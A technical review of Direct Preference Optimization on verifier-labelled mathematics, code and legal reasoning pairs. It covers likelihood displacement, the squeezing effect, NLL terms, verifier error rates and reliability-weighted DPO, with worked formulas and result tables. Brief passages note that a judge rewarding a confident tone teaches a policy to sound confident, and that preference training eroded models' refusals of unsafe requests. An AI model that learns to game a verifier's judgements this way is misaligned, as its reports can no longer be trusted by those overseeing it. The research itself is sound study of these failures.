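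The model solved 12 more problems after forward training, while backward training hardly changed its accuracy. With only 350 test problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the forward gain is encouraging but uncertain.

Both kinds of training reduced the share of its own answers that the model flagged as wrong, from 23% before training to 15% after forward training and 11% after backward training. The backward-trained model's flags were more reliable, with 68% on real errors compared with 51% before training. But it missed more than half of its errors, while the original model missed a third. If most of the backward pairs rewarded a verdict of "correct", the model may simply have learned to give that verdict more often. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers would test this.

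Nikazad and Ramanujan also gave a weight of 1.2 to pairs whose rejected solution was a real mistake by the model, but they didn't test the effect of this weight. Their reported training loss starts at about 7, whereas the average DPO loss with weights near 1 starts at about 0.69, so the reported figure may be a sum over several pairs.

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses separate models to generate solutions and to check them. It trains the generator by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, and the verifier by DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. At test time, it samples many solutions from the generator and selects the one to which the verifier assigns the highest probability.

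Hosseini and colleagues measured how often this pick was correct among $k$ solutions. Repeatedly drawing $k$ new solutions would be expensive, so they scored a fixed set of $N$ and calculated the average over every possible subset of size $k$. Rank the $N$ solutions from 1 (best) to $N$. The solution at rank $j$ is the pick whenever the other $k-1$ solutions all come from the $N-j$ ranked below it. The average, known as the Best-of-$k$ score, is therefore

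$$B_k=\sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1}c_j\,\frac{\binom{N-j}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the solution at rank $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. They used $N=128$ and $k=64$.

Hosseini and colleagues trained LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with unit tests. V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 points on mathematics and 4 to 12 on code. These gains include the benefit of choosing among 64 solutions, which the self-training baselines didn't have. They also compared the DPO verifier with a standard one, trained on the same data to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. On GSM8K, the classifier's choices stopped improving beyond four candidates, while the DPO verifier's improved up to about 16.

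On GSM8K, the DPO verifier's Best-of-64 score rose sharply within 2,000 training updates, while the accuracy of the solutions it wrote itself fell. The DPO loss allows this because both solutions in a pair can become less likely while the margin between them grows. This is a problem when the model has to write solutions rather than only rank them.

### A case from law

A program can also check the final verdict on legal questions with known yes-or-no answers. *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to train small Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The small model first answers a question, and a stronger model diagnoses any error and describes it in general terms, such as ignoring a condition that limits a right. A teacher model then writes a rejected response that makes this kind of error, often on a different question, and a chosen response that corrects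 it.

Li and colleagues keep only the pairs that are hard for the small model to judge. They ask it whether each response is correct, and compute its probability of answering "correct" rather than "incorrect". The difficulty score is this probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. They drop pairs that score below a threshold. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and continues with DPO.

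The table shows the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on four public benchmarks, with each of two teachers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Qwen3-30B teacher | Student of Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o teacher | Student of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 79 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 94 |
| Contract clauses | 87 | 96 | 93 | 92 | 97 |
| Tax-law entailment | 66 | 86 | 73 | 83 | 75 |
| Privacy policies | 47 | 83 | 85 | 67 | 60 |

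Accuracy improved on all four datasets with either teacher. On two private sets of financial documents, it rose from 78% to 92% and from 79% to 90%. These gains come from supervised fine-tuning and DPO together, but a separate comparison shows higher accuracy with DPO than with fine-tuning alone in every setting tested. Li and colleagues don't test the difficulty filter separately. The contract-clause benchmark has only 88 examples, so a difference of a few percentage points on it is very weak evidence.

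Correct verdicts sometimes came with flawed reasoning. Li and colleagues had another model judge the full response and reject it if it contained any error or reached the wrong verdict. On privacy policies, the student of Qwen3-30B got 85% of verdicts right, but only 59% of its responses passed. About a quarter of its responses therefore reached the right verdict with reasoning that the judge considered flawed.

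One of their example pairs shows how this can happen. The question is whether a privacy policy says third parties collect a device's network address. The quoted clause says the app may collect it. The chosen response infers that third parties may do so too, partly because nothing prohibits it, while the rejected response points out that the clause doesn't say this. The dataset's answer is yes, so training discourages the more careful reading of the clause.

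### Models that already reason at length

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of reasoning that include failed attempts, corrections and fresh starts. This complicates step-level pairs, because the model may later correct its first wrong step, and penalising that step could discourage useful exploration. Ordinary pairs have a related problem, since an accepted solution may contain thousands of tokens of abandoned work, which DPO treats as part of the preferred response.

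*ChainPrune* (2026) uses preferences to shorten these chains while keeping the answers correct. It combines DPO with an NLL term meant to stop the model from cutting necessary reasoning. The tests cover competition mathematics and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

The paper measures length only on correct answers, which can make a better model look less concise. Suppose a model solves eight easy problems in 2,000 tokens each. After training, it solves them in 1,800 tokens each and also solves two hard problems in 6,000 tokens each. Its answers are shorter on every problem it could already solve, but its average length has risen from 2,000 to 2,640 tokens. Comparing lengths on problems that both models solve would avoid this.

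The clearest available figure on accuracy comes from experiments by Mohsin and colleagues, in which ordinary DPO improved DeepSeek-R1 8B by only 1.1 points. The large gains of 2024 came from models with much more room to improve, so they are a poor guide to how much the same method would help a strong reasoning model.

### Conditions behind the gains

The most basic requirement is that the model sometimes solves the training problems and sometimes fails. In *DiffCoT*, Llama3-8B and Ministral3-8B initially solved none of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. Even with repeated sampling, they produced too few correct solutions to train on, so the experiment used only two Qwen3 models.

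On ARC-Challenge, by contrast, Pang and colleagues started with a model that was already right 78% of the time. As it improved, wrong answers became scarce, so the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. Harder questions would probably have helped the later rounds more than further sampling on the same ones.

The best results in mathematics also used fresh samples, although not always from the latest model alone. Xiong and colleagues drew 20 solutions to each problem from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. When all 30 came from the current model, the final score fell from 83.9% to 83.1% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH. By the last round, 76% of the sampled solutions were correct and the samples had become less varied, so the previous model's mistakes were probably useful for training.

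The choice of $\beta$ had a similar effect. With $\beta=0.01$, the model improved most in the first round but then lost diversity, and it finished at 81.7% on GSM8K. With $\beta=0.1$, it improved more slowly at first but finished at 83.9%. The setting that performs best after one round can therefore be a poor choice for a longer run.

LegalDrill is an exception because it has a teacher write both responses instead of using fresh samples. But the teacher bases the errors on the student's own, and the student first learns to imitate the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the teacher's text before DPO begins.

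Labels must be reliable but needn't be perfect. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the starting model on ARC-Challenge either reasoned correctly or guessed at random, its 77.8% accuracy would mean about one in ten of its correct answers was lucky. Training still raised accuracy by 8.9 points. The share of lucky answers among the chosen responses was probably higher than one in ten, because questions on which the model guesses are the most likely to produce both right and wrong answers.

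The rejected solutions also have to contain mistakes worth learning from. V-STaR provides some evidence for this. Its verifier did better when the training solutions came from three successively improved generators, with 16 per problem from each, than when all 48 came from the first one. Better generators make fewer obvious mistakes, so the verifier has to learn finer distinctions. But they also write better correct solutions, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

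## Why can DPO make correct solutions less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. In the pair worked through earlier, training raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 4. Lowering the chosen response's by 6 and the rejected one's by 12 would have given the same difference, and so the same loss.

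| | Chosen rises | Both fall |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −60 to −58 | −60 to −66 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −55 to −59 | −55 to −67 |
| Log-ratios to the reference | +2 and −4 | −6 and −12 |
| Margin at β = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| DPO loss | 0.44 | 0.44 |

When both probabilities fall, the policy is about 400 times less likely than the reference to write the correct solution, yet the loss is the same. IPO shares this weakness. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the correct solution's probability "likelihood displacement". It describes the displacement as benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For a mathematics problem, a shift from one correct solution to another would be benign.

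### How a training step can lower the chosen response

DPO's gradient includes a direct upward push on the chosen response, so it isn't obvious why that response should ever become less likely. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)(g^+-g^-)$, which changes the log-probabilities by approximately

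$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\big),$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-)=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(g^+\!\cdot g^--\lVert g^-\rVert^2\big).$$

The first change minus the second is proportional to $\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$, so the step never narrows the gap between the responses. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever

$$g^+\!\cdot g^->\lVert g^+\rVert^2.$$

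A DPO update makes the chosen response less likely only if the chosen and rejected responses' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the bracket is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the chosen response becomes more likely. If the rejected response's gradient grows to 1.2, the bracket becomes 1 − 1.08 = −0.08 and the chosen response becomes less likely.

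That growth is to be expected during training, because the gradient of a token's log-probability is larger when the token is unlikely and shrinks towards zero as the token becomes certain. As DPO makes the rejected response less likely, that response's gradient tends to grow, and the probability of the chosen response can start to fall after rising at first. Xiong and colleagues give a similar explanation for the collapse in reasoning they saw with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

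### Similar responses

Razin and colleagues show that displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained them with DPO to prefer one word over another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, partly in favour of "No" and "Never". (These are averages over ten prompts, measured at the point of the largest fall.)

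The cause lies in how a model scores its next token. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the model's hidden state with a vector that the output layer stores for that token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the vectors have one coordinate, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, so the difference is +1. Moving the hidden state by a small amount $\delta$ in that direction raises the logit of "Yes" by $\delta$, lowers that of "No" by $\delta$ and lowers that of "Never" by $2\delta$. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates and change during training, but the same geometry applies.

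For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over all positions in the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H^+\!\cdot H^--\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition above, with hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation treats the hidden states as freely adjustable. It also replaces a set of coefficients with 1. These coefficients range from −2 to 2 and are mostly positive in practice.

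To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, except in the lowest-scoring group, where it rose. Edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) did not predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the two final hidden states.

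The CHES score also depends on length. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, a preferred response of $n^+$ tokens and a rejected response of $n^-$ tokens would have a score of $n^+(n^--n^+)$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Real hidden states vary, but Razin and colleagues found that the dot product between two responses' hidden states was positive over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B. They therefore used a length-normalised version of the score to filter data.

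They tested the filter on models they were training to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a refusal was labelled as preferred over a response that complied. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO on all the pairs lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

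This result applies only partly to verifier-derived pairs. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. The closest equivalent would be a pair of two accepted or two rejected solutions, which the standard recipe never creates. Razin and colleagues did not test whether CHES also identifies harmful pairs of accepted and rejected solutions to mathematics problems.

### Unlikely rejected responses

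Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the fall by looking at what happens when training pushes down a token that is already unlikely. For a single next-token prediction, a push of strength $\eta$ against token $r$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_r=-\eta\,(1-\pi_r),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,\pi_i\quad\text{for every other token } i.$$

Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. The table shows the result for four possible tokens and $\eta=1$.

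| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9.0% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains more than ten. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which training did not target. If B is the next token of a correct solution, that solution becomes less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. By contrast, pushing down A, which the model often writes, raises the probability of all the alternatives.

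The table leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the terms involving $\pi$ cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises by $\eta$, the rejected token's falls by $\eta$, and the others stay the same. With freely adjustable logits, the chosen token would always become more likely. But once two solutions diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different text, and nothing offsets the downward pushes along the rejected solution. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses DPO with a similar simplified model and notes that several of that model's predictions also appear in real language models.

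Ren and Sutherland tested their explanation on 5,000 examples from each of two chat datasets, with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both became less likely. To find out where the probability went, they took the most likely next token at every position in the chosen response and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight passes through the data, the sum rose from −113 to −63, which means the model was putting much more probability on its most likely next tokens, whether or not they were good.

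Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to those of a conventionally trained model 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. A model's own samples are already fairly likely, so on-policy training provides much of this benefit without the extra step.

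### Solutions that differ in one step

A hard negative may share most of its text with a correct solution. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that such overlap is often large, so an unlimited penalty on wrong solutions can damage the model. The shared opening cancels in the DPO margin, so this concern applies mainly to the text after the error. In sample 6 of Beth's cookie problem, the model wrongly counts 98 cookies and then correctly divides by 16. Preferring sample 1 to sample 6 pushes the probability of this division up in sample 1 and down in sample 6. The two contexts are so similar that these pushes partly oppose each other.

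The CHES score gives a similar picture. Let $P$ be the sum of the hidden states over the shared steps, and $S^+$ and $S^-$ the sums over the two endings. Then

$$\text{CHES}=(P+S^+)\cdot(S^--S^+).$$

If the endings are about equally long and have similar hidden states, the score is close to zero. An unrelated wrong solution of the same length would usually have a negative score, so the theory predicts more displacement from the hard negative. A much longer wrong ending could make the score positive. Edit distance failed to predict displacement, which is some reassurance, but chat datasets probably contain few pairs as close as two solutions that differ in one step.

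By contrast, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to easy negatives, to which the model already assigns a much lower probability than to the chosen response. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ reduces the push against them, but often not enough. Filtering by CHES would tend to remove hard negatives, but this explanation is a reason to keep them.

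The condition $g^+\!\cdot g^->\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ helps to reconcile the two. A very similar wrong solution may be safe as long as the model assigns it about the same probability as the correct one. The risk is greatest when the wrong solution is similar and much less likely. A plausible mistake the model often makes is therefore a better rejected response than an edited one the model would never generate. The accuracy results so far also suggest that hard negatives can be worth the risk. MathVerifier's filtered pairs beat random ones, and PACE's pairs of failed and corrected solutions did not reduce accuracy.

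If training on a pair lowers the probability of its chosen solution, giving that pair a larger weight lowers it further. For example, if a step would have lowered the solution's log-probability by 0.1, doubling the weight lowers it by 0.2. MathVerifier's weights favour wrong solutions with low probability under the model, where squeezing should be strongest, but the weights vary too little to add much risk. WPO instead gives less weight to unlikely rejected responses, and its gains came mainly from the factor for the rejected response, as we would expect from squeezing.

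A developer could reduce the weight of pairs with high CHES scores instead of removing them, but in a long training run a small weight may only delay the fall in the chosen solution's probability.

### Tests on mathematics pairs

Lin and Han (2026) ran the most direct test on nearly identical solutions in *Surgical Post-Training*. They collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct each one with as few changes as possible. They then discarded pairs in which the corrections changed more than 60% of the text, and compared several losses on the remaining pairs, about 4,000 in total.

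The main alternative to DPO has a separate term for each response. With $r^+$ and $r^-$ as the two implicit rewards, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r^+)-\log\sigma(-r^-).$$

Unlike DPO, this loss distinguishes between the two outcomes at the start of this section. It is 1.11 when the chosen response becomes more likely and 1.30 when both responses become less likely. A second version of the loss subtracts $\delta$, a running average of all the implicit rewards, from both $r^+$ and $r^-$.

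| Training loss | Average on six mathematics tests | Connect Four | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Separate terms | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| Separate terms with running average | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO did not improve the model's average performance in mathematics, although it nearly tripled its score at spotting winning moves in Connect Four. Late in training, the implicit reward of the corrected solutions stopped growing, while the implicit reward of the wrong ones fell sharply. Lin and Han conclude that learning a relative ranking is not enough for problems with definite answers.

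Their best result doesn't fully support that explanation. If every implicit reward falls by the same amount, so does the running average, and the loss stays the same, so it penalises a uniform fall in probability no more than DPO does. For a single pair, $\delta$ is the midpoint of the two rewards, and the loss becomes $-2\log\sigma(m/2)$. Its gradient factor is $\beta\,\sigma(-m/2)$, which at a margin of $m = 3$ is almost four times DPO's. Some of the advantage may therefore come from gradients that shrink more slowly as the margin grows. DPO with a smaller $\beta$ and a correspondingly higher learning rate would be a useful control.

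DPO can also make correct solutions more likely. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics pairs labelled by correctness. With 67,822 pairs sampled from models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, the chosen solutions became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The paper's explanation is that the model could reproduce these chosen solutions, but often could not reproduce those from a 235-billion-parameter model.

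Preferring shorter solutions seems particularly risky. *ChainPrune* reports that reasoning got worse when DPO favoured the shorter of two similar chains of thought. It attributes the decline to gradients that make the two responses' probabilities rise or fall together. In one of its examples, both chains solve an equation using the same steps. That pair is more like Razin and colleagues' pairs of refusals than a correct solution paired with a wrong one. The rejected response is also longer by design, which tends to raise the CHES score.

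### Limiting the push against rejected responses

Wang, Li and colleagues designed a method for reasoning pairs that reduces the push against the rejected response when it is too similar to the chosen one. In *VPO* (2025), they measure similarity with $\mathcal{V}$-usable information, which is how much seeing one text helps a particular kind of model to predict another. A simplified version of their approach multiplies the rejected response's gradient by a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The chosen response's change is then proportional to

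$$\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\kappa\,g^+\!\cdot g^-.$$

In the earlier example, where the bracket was −0.08, setting $\kappa=0.8$ makes it about +0.14. Unlike a pair weight, $\kappa$ can turn a fall in the correct solution's likelihood into a rise. But if $\kappa$ is too small, the model learns little from its mistakes.

The experiments used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with 30,000 to 40,000 pairs for each model. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, Wang, Li and colleagues report improvements over DPO of 7.8% on MATH-500 and 13.25% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. These large gains come from the kind of pairs where squeezing should matter.

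DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the policy makes the chosen response less likely than the reference does. The penalty would apply when the log-probabilities of both responses fall, but not when that of the chosen response rises. Pal and colleagues thought displacement, the fall in the chosen response's likelihood, came from pairs with a small edit distance, but Razin and colleagues' experiments on chat data did not confirm this. That weakens their explanation but not the case for the penalty, which doesn't depend on what caused the fall.

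If the shared text is easy to identify, a developer can leave it out of the loss. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of the Ling language models, does this for pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting. It computes the DPO loss only on the formatting, so that training doesn't penalise valid reasoning in the rejected response. For Beth's problem, this would suit a pair such as samples 2 and 8, where the only fault is in the final sentence.

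### Does an NLL term help?

The most common safeguard is a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, but Pang et al. and Xiong et al. reached opposite conclusions about it. The table shows their GSM8K scores.

| Starting model | Score at the start | Rounds | DPO | DPO with NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang: Llama-2-70B-Chat | 55.6 | 1 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| Pang: the same model, fine-tuned on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 1 | 60.3 | 73.1 |
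| Xiong: Gemma-1.1 7B, fine-tuned for 100 steps | 50.8 | 1 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Xiong: Gemma-1.1 7B, fine-tuned for three passes | 77.5 | 3 | 83.9 | 81.7 |

MATH scores in Xiong and colleagues' experiments followed the same pattern. The NLL term raised scores by 2.2 points after light fine-tuning but lowered them by 1.7 after three passes. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the term helps when the starting model hasn't yet learned the task properly. Their comparison supports this because they used the same model and type of problem, although the number of rounds also changed.

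Pang and colleagues' second row fits this explanation less well. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions had already raised accuracy by almost ten points, but DPO without the NLL term then lowered it by about five. The log-probability of the chosen solutions also fell more steeply during DPO than when training began from the original model. This looks like displacement rather than a lack of earlier training. The steeper fall also agrees with Ren and Sutherland's prediction that squeezing is stronger when the model is already confident in a few outputs. However, Pang and colleagues' fine-tuning was much lighter than Xiong and colleagues' three passes through 510,000 solutions.

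The size and number of training steps may explain more of the disagreement. Pang and colleagues used a learning rate of $7\times10^{-7}$ for up to 5,000 steps per round. Xiong and colleagues used $4\times10^{-7}$ for Gemma-1.1, and their best models usually appeared after 150 to 600 steps. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was up to about 15 times as large for Pang and colleagues as for a 600-step run by Xiong and colleagues. In Xiong and colleagues' preliminary runs, DPO worked at the lower learning rate but collapsed at $10^{-6}$. Their well-trained model may not have changed enough for displacement to do much harm.

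The pairs also differed, in that Pang and colleagues' accepted set included human-written solutions, while Xiong and colleagues' pairs contained only model samples. An NLL term can help a model learn text that it would be unlikely to produce, such as those human-written solutions.

The NLL term can also hurt the model over several rounds by making it repeat its accepted solutions. With the term, Xiong and colleagues' best model came from the second round, not the third. Partway through the third round, the average log-probability was −126 for chosen solutions and −222 for rejected ones, compared with −166 and −350 without the term. Xiong and colleagues take the higher probabilities of both as a sign that the model had lost variety. But Pang and colleagues' model kept improving with the term, perhaps because they sampled at a higher temperature in later rounds, which preserved enough variety.

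The strength of the safeguard also depends on the length of the solution. Pang and colleagues divide the NLL term by the number of tokens $T$ and multiply it by a coefficient $\alpha$, which they set to 1. Adding its gradient to DPO's means the chosen solution becomes less likely only if

$$\frac{g^+\!\cdot g^-}{\lVert g^+\rVert^2}>1+\frac{\alpha}{T\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

Without the term, the threshold is 1. With $\beta=0.1$ and a solution of 100 tokens, the term raises it to 1.2 at the first step and to about 3.1 at a margin of 3. The term gives more protection later in training, when the rejected solution's gradient is likely to have grown. But for a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens, the threshold is only 1.002 at the first step and 1.02 at a margin of 3. A setting that works for short GSM8K solutions may therefore give almost no protection to a model that reasons at length.

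Pair weights can also weaken the protection that the NLL term provides. If the weight multiplies only the DPO part of the loss, doubling the weight halves how much the NLL term raises the threshold, from 0.2 to 0.1 at the first step for the 100-token solution. Applying the weight to the whole loss avoids this. A developer who weights hard negatives more heavily should therefore track the log-probability of the chosen solutions as well as the margin.

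## What happens when the verifier is wrong or incomplete?

DPO can make correct solutions less likely even when every label is right. Verifier errors add a separate problem, because they mark as rejected a response that is as good as the preferred one, or better. A verifier can reject a correct answer, accept a wrong one, or accept a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

### Three ways to misjudge a response

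Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Cai and colleagues checked responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 500 MATH problems and found that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. In one case, the model wrote 0.028672 and the stored answer was the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such errors to ordinary words in the response or the stored answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that false rejections are more common when the policy is stronger.

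A judge model errs in both directions. On the same 500 problems, the judge that Cai and colleagues tried rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 wrong ones. In one of the accepted responses, the boxes for the final answer were empty.

These counts don't include the last fault, because the answer is right. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such solutions by what went wrong. A model may find x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|, or divide by x without checking that it isn't zero. It may also use an unsound method that happens to give the right number, or write the correct value after confused steps that don't lead to it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that these solutions can limit self-training, since the model appears to learn sound reasoning when it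 doesn't.

### From wrong verdicts to wrong pairs

Let $a$ be the false acceptance rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong response, and $b$ the false rejection rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. At a solve rate of $p$ (here the true rate, not the rate the verifier reports), the verifier accepts a share

$$A=p(1-b)+(1-p)a$$

of all responses. The share of accepted responses that are wrong, $u$, and the share of rejected responses that are correct, $v$, are

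$$u=\frac{(1-p)\,a}{A},\qquad v=\frac{p\,b}{1-A}.$$

If we draw one accepted and one rejected response independently, the pair is in the right order with probability $(1-u)(1-v)$ and reversed with probability $uv$. Otherwise the pair is a hidden tie, meaning both responses are correct or both are wrong. The table uses $a=0.05$ and $b=0.1$.

| True solve rate | Right order | Both correct | Both wrong | Reversed |
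|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48.4% | 0.3% | 51.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 85.7% | 9.0% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 33.2% | 66.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Reversed pairs are rare at every solve rate. On hard and easy problems, most pairs are hidden ties.

If errors depend only on whether the response is correct, the ties average out. With $s^+$ and $s^-$ as the mean scores of correct and wrong responses, the average direction of a pair at the first step is

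$$(1-u-v)(s^+-s^-),\qquad 1-u-v=\frac{p(1-p)(1-a-b)}{A(1-A)}.$$

When the developer uses every possible pair, the expected number of pairs is proportional to $A(1-A)$, which cancels the denominator. The first step is then the usual policy gradient multiplied by $1-a-b$, which is the same for every prompt. With a fixed number of pairs per prompt, the useful part of the gradient shrinks to 48% at a solve rate of 0.05 and 33% at 0.95, but the noise does not shrink.

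The sign reverses only if $a+b$ exceeds 1. The judge that Cai and colleagues tried comes close to that. They report error counts rather than rates, and the rates depend on how many of the 500 responses were correct. Whatever that number was, the two rates add up to at least $(\sqrt{81}+\sqrt{168})^2/500$, or 0.96, so the judge was at best barely better than chance on these problems. Other judges do much better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 92% of judgements about medical and science responses.

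A real verifier's errors depend on more than whether the answer is correct. A checker that can't parse decimals rejects them every time, so the policy learns to write fractions, which does little harm. A judge that accepts a confident tone in place of a proof teaches the policy to sound confident, and more data of the same kind won't remove that bias.

### Weights that seek out bad labels

Weighting by difficulty gives more weight to the prompts with the worst labels. Suppose the model can never solve a problem and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong responses. With 16 samples, the verifier will accept at least one 56% of the time, and usually exactly one. In that case, Ma and colleagues' difficulty weight would be 1.94, close to its maximum, even though both responses in the pair are wrong.

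Weighting by surprise has a similar effect. Suppose a judge errs on 22% of correct responses and 22% of wrong ones, so that about 5% of pairs are reversed at a solve rate of 0.5. Suppose also that the policy contradicts the label on 80% of the reversed pairs and 20% of the others. Reversed pairs make up about 17% of the contradicted ones, and giving contradicted pairs a weight of 3 raises the reversed pairs' share of the total weight from 5% to 9%. DPO's own factor $\sigma(-m)$ already gives contradicted pairs more weight, since it is 20 times as large at a margin of −3 as at a margin of 3.

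### Reliability-Weighted DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do the opposite and reduce the influence of pairs whose label the policy contradicts. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The label reports the true preference with probability $\omega$ and its opposite otherwise, so the probability of the observed label is

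$$\omega\,\sigma(m)+(1-\omega)\,\sigma(-m).$$

With $\omega=1$ this is ordinary DPO. A pair with $\omega=\tfrac12$ has no effect, and one with $\omega=0$ trains the policy in the reverse direction. Reliability is therefore not a pair weight, which could never reverse a gradient. The gradient factor is

$$\beta\,\frac{(2\omega-1)\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)}{\omega\,\sigma(m)+(1-\omega)\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

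The algorithm estimates the reliabilities and the policy in turn:

1. Train with ordinary DPO first, so that the margins carry some information. In the language-model runs this took 43 of 621 updates.
2. Divide every margin by a robust measure of their spread, 1.4826 times the median distance from the median.
3. Set $\omega=1$ for each pair whose scaled margin is above a cut, −0.85 in these runs. Below the cut, lower $\omega$ by a formula that balances the fit to the label against a penalty for distrusting it.
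4. Train the policy with the new reliabilities, then return to step 2.

The penalty stops growing once $\omega$ is small enough, which makes a complete reversal possible. But with the settings for the language model, $\omega$ settles at about 0.90, 0.64 and 0.57 for scaled margins of −1, −2 and −3, and never falls below 0.54. A contradicted pair's gradient is at most $2\omega-1$ times DPO's. That limit is little more than a quarter when $\omega$ is 0.64, and when $\omega$ is 0.54 the pair has almost no influence.

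Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can do. If the true difference in reward between two responses is $d$, and correct and flipped labels are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knows $d$ will misjudge a single label with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

This is 27% at a difference of 1 and 5% at a difference of 3. To recover every flip among $n$ pairs, the differences must be about $\log n$, which is 9.9 for the 20,000 pairs in the experiment.

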